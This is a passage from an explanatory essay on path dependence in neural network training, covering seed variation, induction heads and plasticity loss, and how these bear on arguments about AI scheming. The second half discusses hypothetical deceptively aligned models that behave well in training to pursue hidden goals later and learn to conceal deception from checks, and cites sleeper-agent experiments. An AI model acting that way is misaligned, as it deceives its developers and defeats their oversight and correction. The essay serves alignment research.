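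Comparing runs after the same number of epochs can also confuse the effect of the path with the effect of training speed. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared runs at the same training loss instead, in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared in their controlled tasks. Changing the strength of Adam's rescaling still led to internal differences, and on a 100-class image dataset it changed which images remained hard for the network.

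### Fifty language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Training a large one many times is expensive, so most studies of seeds use small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

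Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, where the loss suddenly jumped during training. Individual answers varied much more. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. For a question with four equally common answers, that means two models choose the same one about 62% of the time.

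Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the seeds at each size. At first all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they learned how common each token is and became more alike. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they began to use context, and their predictions improved but grew less alike. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the models differed more after training than before it.

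These differences are large enough to identify a model. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models apart by the text they generated, even when the models differed only in their random seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces some of this to the initialization. It reports that a randomly initialized model already favors certain tokens, and that these preferences remain detectable throughout training. Detectable differences may still have little effect on what a model can do.

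### Behavior outside the training data

Seeds can matter more when a task goes beyond the training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and tested on longer problems than those in training. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some seeds doing well and others poorly, so an average over seeds would describe few of the individual models.

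A similar split can occur during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of the same five sizes as PolyPythias, with ten seeds per size. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned to attend to the relevant earlier tokens, and the timing depended on the seed. The paper cites earlier evidence that larger models are more likely to acquire such abilities, so some of this variation may shrink with size.

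### Induction heads form on schedule

The best-known evidence against path dependence concerns induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a language model use information from earlier tokens. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head finds the earlier pair and raises the probability of "B". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

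Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed that the timing is predictable from the training settings. The number of tokens needed is roughly proportional to

B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where B is the number of text sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence. Doubling the batch size therefore raises the number of tokens needed by about 55% but lowers the number of updates by about 23%. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size did not significantly improve the prediction. For six combinations of settings, the team repeated the training with three seeds and found little variation.

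The exact data seen around that time also seem to matter little. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), induction heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the window when the heads normally form. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a broader pattern, in which 18 runs, six for each of three architectures, went through the same sequence of phases as the models learned the statistics of longer and longer word sequences.

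Even when the timing is predictable, the networks can differ inside. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a model with 144 attention heads three times. The main body started from the same random weights each time, while the token-specific weights, the data order and the division of text into tokens varied. No head became an induction head in more than one run. When the body came from a model already trained on English, the induction heads appeared in nearly the same places each time. The earlier training, unlike the random starting weights, had fixed their location.

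### When earlier training hampers later learning

Early training can also make later learning harder, an effect *Scaling Laws for Transfer* called "ossification" in 2021. In experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, a first stage of training on 1 million words left the model with 24% to 51% higher perplexity, a measure of error in predicting English, after a second stage of 10 or 30 million words than it had without the first stage. After a second stage of 100 million words, perplexity was still 6% to 13% higher. Longer first stages helped early in the second stage, but much of their benefit faded as that stage continued.

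Very long pretraining can cause a similar problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but over 2% worse on several standard tests after fine-tuning to follow instructions. In separate experiments with small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline.

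Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a fixed amount of Vietnamese, a ninth language. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, though the effect was fairly small. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages showed the same decline, so abrupt changes of language cannot be the only cause.

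Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating this trend to one billion parameters puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly in line with the result of Springer and colleagues. Because the Vietnamese training had a fixed length, the experiment shows only that learning was slower, not that the models would still differ after unlimited training.

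The order of the data leaves a trace too. In the matrix factorization example, the same two pushes gave different matrices in different orders. The same happens with ordinary gradient steps. If a model takes one small step on data source A and one on source B, reversing the order changes the final weights by about

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives for each source. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this expression to work out which of two language models had trained on which source first. The method was right in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, but the trace faded with further training. Reordering a whole dataset may also have only modest effects. According to *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), models trained on randomly ordered text and on three orderings by linguistic difficulty passed through the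 same phases, and differences in stability narrowed in larger models.

### Strong and weak path dependence by setup

Whether path dependence is strong or weak depends on both the training setup and the property measured.

| Training setup | Strong path dependence | Weak path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers, SGD with a low learning rate | Test accuracy at different starting scales | Training accuracy |
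| Small image classifiers, Adam or well-tuned SGD | Basin reached after a tiny early change | Test accuracy at different starting scales |
| Language models up to 410 million parameters | Individual answers, rare tokens, location of induction heads | Average accuracy, order of phases, timing of induction heads |
| Models trained on addition | Success on longer problems | – |
| Fine-tuning after very long pretraining | Final performance at one billion parameters | No decline at 7 billion, up to 3 trillion tokens |

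Several of these results suggest that path dependence weakens as language models grow. But the 50 PolyPythias runs only cover models up to 410 million parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The only repeated runs of larger models that van der Wal and colleagues mention are ten models with 7 billion parameters, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. Even if larger models agree more on average, they could still differ on rare inputs or on tasks unlike their training data, where the smaller models varied most.

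## What does this mean for alignment arguments that assume a fixed simplicity prior?

Two models can do equally well in training and still behave differently on new inputs. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about an extreme case called scheming, or deceptive alignment. A schemer behaves well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. It can behave exactly like a model with the intended goal throughout training, so the training data alone does not determine which one a developer gets.

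Some predictions about scheming depend on the assumption of a fixed simplicity prior. Under this assumption, training selects among well-fitting models using a single simplicity ranking that does not change with the data or the path training takes. This is close to assuming an explicit regularizer, although nobody has written one down for a model's goals.

### Why a schemer might be the simplest model

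The best-known version of the argument comes from Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). It assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it understands the world, including what its trainers want. Three kinds of model could then get perfect scores. An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model does what the trainers want only as a means to some other goal.

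Hubinger divides each model into a world model, a planning procedure and an objective. Internally aligned models, corrigibly aligned models and schemers need equally good world models and planning procedures, so they differ mainly in the length of the objective. The internally aligned model has to store a full description of what the trainers want, and the corrigibly aligned model a reliable way of locating it. A schemer can store any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, and work out while running how to please its trainers. As the trainers' goal becomes more complicated, the schemer's objective stays the same length while the other two grow, so if training always finds the simplest model that fits, it will eventually find a schemer.

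The schemer's extra reasoning takes computation, so a bias towards fast models would count against it. Hubinger doubts this bias will help much. In one experiment with translation models, test error was worst at about the smallest size that could fit the training data. Hubinger infers that a strong preference for less computation would make models generalize badly, and that developers would therefore move away from it.

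### How much simpler would a schemer be?

*Simplicity arguments* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes several meanings of "simple." It can mean that a short computer program would do the same job, though the program's length depends on the programming language. It can mean that the network uses few parameters. Or it can mean "more probable in advance," which makes it trivially true that simple models are more likely. Carlsmith mostly uses the second meaning, because it gives a concrete reason to expect training to favor simple networks: parameters that one task doesn't need are available for others.

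On this measure the schemer's advantage looks small. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to appear honest. It saves only the extra parameters needed to aim its behavior at that concept instead of a simpler one. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is about 50 parameters at most.

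Whether 50 bits is a small number depends on how training converts simplicity into probability. It is negligible compared with a trillion parameters. But in the simplicity priors of theoretical computer science, each additional bit halves a program's probability, so 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Hubinger takes this second view and describes developers as some number of "bits underwater". Ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one against them, which a modest change to training might overcome, whereas 10,000 bits might require a completely different kind of training. Carlsmith does not assume that probability follows simplicity in this way. None of the results on implicit regularization establishes how much each bit changes the probability, so they do not settle whether 50 bits matter.

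Carlsmith raises two further problems for a very strong simplicity bias. If the training path did not matter, the bias should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were maximizing hydrogen, even a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with it, which Carlsmith finds hard to believe. A strong bias could also remove the motive for scheming. On the usual account, a schemer behaves well partly to stop training from changing its goal, but good behavior cannot protect the goal if training will simplify it anyway.

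### The argument from the path

The simplicity argument applies to what Hubinger calls a world of low path dependence, in which similar training runs converge on the same simple solution. One piece of evidence that training has low path dependence is grokking, in which a network trains on an arithmetic task for a long time without generalizing and then learns the exact algorithm. Another comes from Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random initial weights until the network fit the data. The two methods found particular functions with similar probabilities.

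There is also evidence for high path dependence, such as copies of BERT that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but argued that scheming was the likely result either way. His argument for the high path dependence case does not depend on a fixed prior.

It starts with a model that has learned proxies, meaning goals that usually go along with a high score. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. As training becomes more varied, such proxies start to cost points. Meanwhile the model learns more about the world, and eventually about its own training. Hubinger compares three ways in which its behavior could then improve:

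- Training perfects the proxies before the model understands that it is in training. This is unlikely for a complicated goal, because each refinement of a proxy brings a smaller gain, while most of the early gains come from learning about the world.
- Training replaces the proxies with a pointer to what the trainers want. Getting the pointer right takes many corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees, for instance, will follow the wrong animal if a human raised it.
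- Training extends the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants gold coins forever, and knows that it is in training, has a reason to do whatever scores well now. This one change puts all its knowledge of the trainers' wishes to use.

After the third change, the model scores equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so training has little reason to alter the goal again.

Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could make that change, since it moves in small steps and follows only local improvements. Extending a goal from one episode to all time might bring no benefit until the change was complete, especially if the model also had to develop new reasoning about when to cooperate. Earlier training will also have brought the model close to some harmless goals. For example, a model that collects round gold objects needs only a slight correction to collect gold coins.

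On the other hand, so many long-term goals could motivate scheming that one of them may be closer still. Carlsmith compares this to a neighborhood with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. A model might also acquire an ambitious long-term goal without any pressure towards scheming, then begin to scheme once it understood its situation. Carlsmith finds the two possibilities together "fairly worrying", but allows that the path training takes might not matter. With enough training, a strong preference for speed could turn a schemer into a model that simply seeks reward, or a strong preference for simple goals could turn a reward-seeker into a schemer.

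### Do more possible schemers make scheming more likely?

The restaurant comparison is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general form, in which we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys and should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the case of scheming, the Xs are the many long-term goals that would give a model a reason to behave well in training, and the Ys are the few goals that would make it value good behavior for its own sake.

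Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 gets most of the others wrong, yet trained networks generalize.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so isn't the explanation either. Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would give 50%. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%. Linear regression is a simpler example, since gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest solution however many others fit.

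Belrose and Pope also reject the simplicity argument. They suggest that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. For example, networks favor functions whose output changes gradually with the input, but a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

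In a comment on the essay, Hubinger replied that one should count programs rather than functions. If every program is the start of an endless string of random bits, a program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, because the bits after it can be anything. Memorizing the data takes a longer program than learning the pattern, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize.

A fixed simplicity prior can still favor schemers, even if each of them is more complex than the aligned alternative. Suppose the simplest aligned objective takes 20 bits to specify. A scheming objective takes 25 bits, of which 15 specify that the goal is long-term and 10 specify which goal it is. Each scheming objective is then 32 times less likely than the aligned one, but there are 2¹⁰ of them, so together they are 32 times more likely.

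One of the essay's two authors answered that giving short programs more probability is a substantive assumption, and that there is no reason to expect results about idealized programs to apply to neural networks. This objection seems right, though Hubinger's calculation is valid for the prior it assumes. The dispute is about whether gradient descent behaves like that prior. Hubinger agreed that applying such theory to real systems is "quite fraught" and pointed to experiments on sleeper agents, models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave deceptively. Further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. As another commenter noted, this is evidence about whether such behavior persists once it exists, but hardly any evidence about whether ordinary training would create it.

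Carlsmith replied that counting is only a starting point for someone who does not know what training favors. Generalization shows that training has some bias, but not that the bias works against schemers. If networks generalize because training favors simple functions, we still have to ask whether schemers are simpler. Carlsmith was more interested in the direct evidence about biases that Belrose and Pope had mentioned briefly, since good evidence of that kind would make the counting argument unimportant.

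### Closed-form biases

Some alignment researchers use the term "closed-form inductive bias" for what a fixed prior would have to provide. A bias has a closed form if we can inspect two circuits that both solve a task and tell, from that alone, which one training is more likely to produce. The rule might be to prefer the circuit with fewer connections, or it might combine penalties for size, depth and lack of modularity. Without a closed form, we would have to predict which circuits form in the first tenth of training, then which ones form next given those, and so on to the end.

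A fixed simplicity prior is the informal counterpart of an explicit regularizer R. Both score finished models, so we can use them to predict the result of training without running it. The prior has a less strict requirement, since it only has to rank results by how likely they are, whereas R has to be lowest exactly where training ends. But assuming such a prior is also more ambitious, because it has to work for circuits inside large networks.

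A bias can lack a closed form even if training is perfectly repeatable. Gradient flow on a single ReLU neuron, started from zero, reaches the same weights every time on a given dataset, but no informative function of the weights describes where it ends. Low path dependence therefore combines the claim that repeated runs agree with the claim that they agree on the simplest model, and the first can be true without the second. Evidence that different seeds give similar models supports only the first.

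The behavioral selection model, a more recent framework for predicting AI motivations, puts less weight on simplicity. It first favors motivations that would produce behavior that training rewards and developers choose to deploy. Several motivations do this equally well, including a desire for reward, a long-term goal that motivates scheming, and a patchwork of narrow habits that happens to suit the training tasks. Which of them the AI ends up with then depends on an implicit prior, which covers everything else that affects the result, such as habits from pretraining, simplicity, speed and the number of possible goals.

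Separating the two steps shows that rewarding good behavior more consistently cannot by itself rule out schemers, since they also behave well. But the second step still needs a prior that someone can state in advance. The framework's proponents accept that strong path dependence would make the framework a poor guide. For instance, a model that trainers catch cheating early might never try a subtler way to cheat, even if the subtler way would have earned more reward. The proponents also warn that AI systems' own reflection may shape their motivations more than selection does.

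### A fixed prior on three datasets

We can test the assumption of a fixed simplicity prior with Vardi and Shamir's dataset of three examples for a ReLU neuron. They do not discuss priors over models, so the argument below is a deduction from their theorem.

A fixed prior gives every setting of the weights a probability before training. A dataset then rules out the weights that do not fit it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the prior must make the same prediction for any two datasets with the same zero-loss solutions.

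For g = 1, 2 and 5, the zero-loss solutions are the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1. Suppose the prior gives each of the three weights an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that small weights are more probable. Fitting the data determines the first two weights and leaves only values of at most 1 for the third.

| g | Most probable s under the prior | Average s under the prior | s reached by gradient flow |
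|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

A different prior would change the numbers in the second and third columns, but each column would still have the same number in every row. Only the last column depends on g. Tiny random starting weights do not remove the difference, since the runs that reach zero loss still end near these three values.

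The prior still fails here even if it favors broad solutions, meaning those around which the loss stays low. Near any solution with s below 1, the neuron is inactive on the third example, so the loss does not depend on g, and each such solution is equally broad in all three datasets.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how breadth enters Bayesian inference, which updates a prior according to how well each setting of the weights fits. With n examples, the negative logarithm of the probability of a region around a solution is, up to a shared constant, about

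nℓ + λ ln n,

where ℓ is the average loss at the solution and λ is a measure of complexity that is lower for broader solutions. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex, aligned one, but a λ that is lower by 10. The simple solution is then more probable until n reaches about 9,100. So even with a fixed prior, the preferred solution can change with the amount of data, and a model that fits slightly worse can win. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as a possible obstacle to alignment, but they note that stochastic gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights.

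Hubinger's argument from simplicity has the same structure as the test with three datasets. By assumption, all three kinds of model get perfect scores. This could be true under two training programs that produce different gradients. A fixed ranking would select the same kind of model in both cases, but gradient descent might not.

Researchers could test for this by training agents on several versions of a game in which "get the coin" and "go right" always earn the same reward. The versions would differ only in how often each kind of level appears or in what order. If agents trained on different versions consistently pursued different goals when the coin was moved, a fixed ranking of the two goals could not explain the result.

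### How much does the counterexample prove?

The differences in the table are very small, so a fixed ranking by length works well as a rough rule but fails as an exact one. A rough rule might be enough for either side of the argument if schemers were far simpler, or far more complicated, than every alternative. But if Carlsmith is right that the difference in simplicity is tiny, a rough rule may be too imprecise to show which is simpler.

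Describing gradient descent with a prior is also a weaker claim than saying it minimizes an exact regularizer. Values of −0.04, −0.11 and −0.21 are all unsurprising under the normal distribution above, so no single run contradicts it. But the result shifts systematically with a factor the prior leaves out. Such a prior could still give reasonable odds for broad categories of model, which is roughly what the experiments of Mingard and colleagues support.

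Gradient descent can still be biased towards simple solutions even if no fixed ranking describes which solutions it prefers. In matrix factorization, for example, it tends towards low rank. Someone who expects training to produce simple models can therefore accept every impossibility theorem about R and still be broadly right.

The largest difficulty in applying this result to alignment is that it concerns a neuron, while the alignment arguments concern a model's goals. The neuron has three weights, no knowledge of the world and nothing that resembles planning. It shows that even if a model is the simplest of those that fit the data, it doesn't follow that training will produce it. It doesn't show how often this inference fails in language models, or whether the failures would make scheming more or less likely.

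### Less confidence in both directions

The confident version of the simplicity argument, which infers scheming from the length of the objective alone, depends most on the fixed prior. Without that prior, the argument also needs to explain how training would produce scheming. Hubinger's argument from the path offers an explanation, but it depends on the order in which a model acquires its goals and its knowledge of training, and Carlsmith's objection about small steps shows how uncertain that order is.

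Confident arguments against scheming have a similar weakness. Belrose and Pope are right that a large number of possible schemers does not make scheming likely. However, rejecting the fixed prior only removes a reason to expect schemers, and an estimate of 0.1% needs positive evidence that training avoids them. A general preference for gradual functions is itself a rough rule about finished models, and it might not hold for a model whose early training pushed it towards a long-term goal.

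If path dependence makes a model's early goals persist, developers can inspect those goals before the model knows enough to hide them. Hubinger recommends doing this with interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals. Inspecting later is riskier, because training away signs of deception may only teach the model to hide them better. Carlsmith similarly sees an opportunity to correct long-term goals before a model understands its situation, but warns that this period may be short. A model that has read much of the internet may already know most of what it needs to understand its situation.

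Early checks and early interventions rely on different kinds of path dependence. A check is useful only if the property it measures lasts until the end of training. If later training replaces the circuits responsible for that property, a model that passes early can still fail later. An intervention must also change the outcome in a predictable direction, so sensitivity to early changes is not enough. In the image classifiers, altering one weight at the start led to a different final network but gave no control over which one.

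Strong path dependence would also make it harder to apply one model's safety results to another. A company that copied another's training method with small changes could get a model with different goals, even if both models scored the same on every test. The company would therefore have to repeat the early checks on its own training run.
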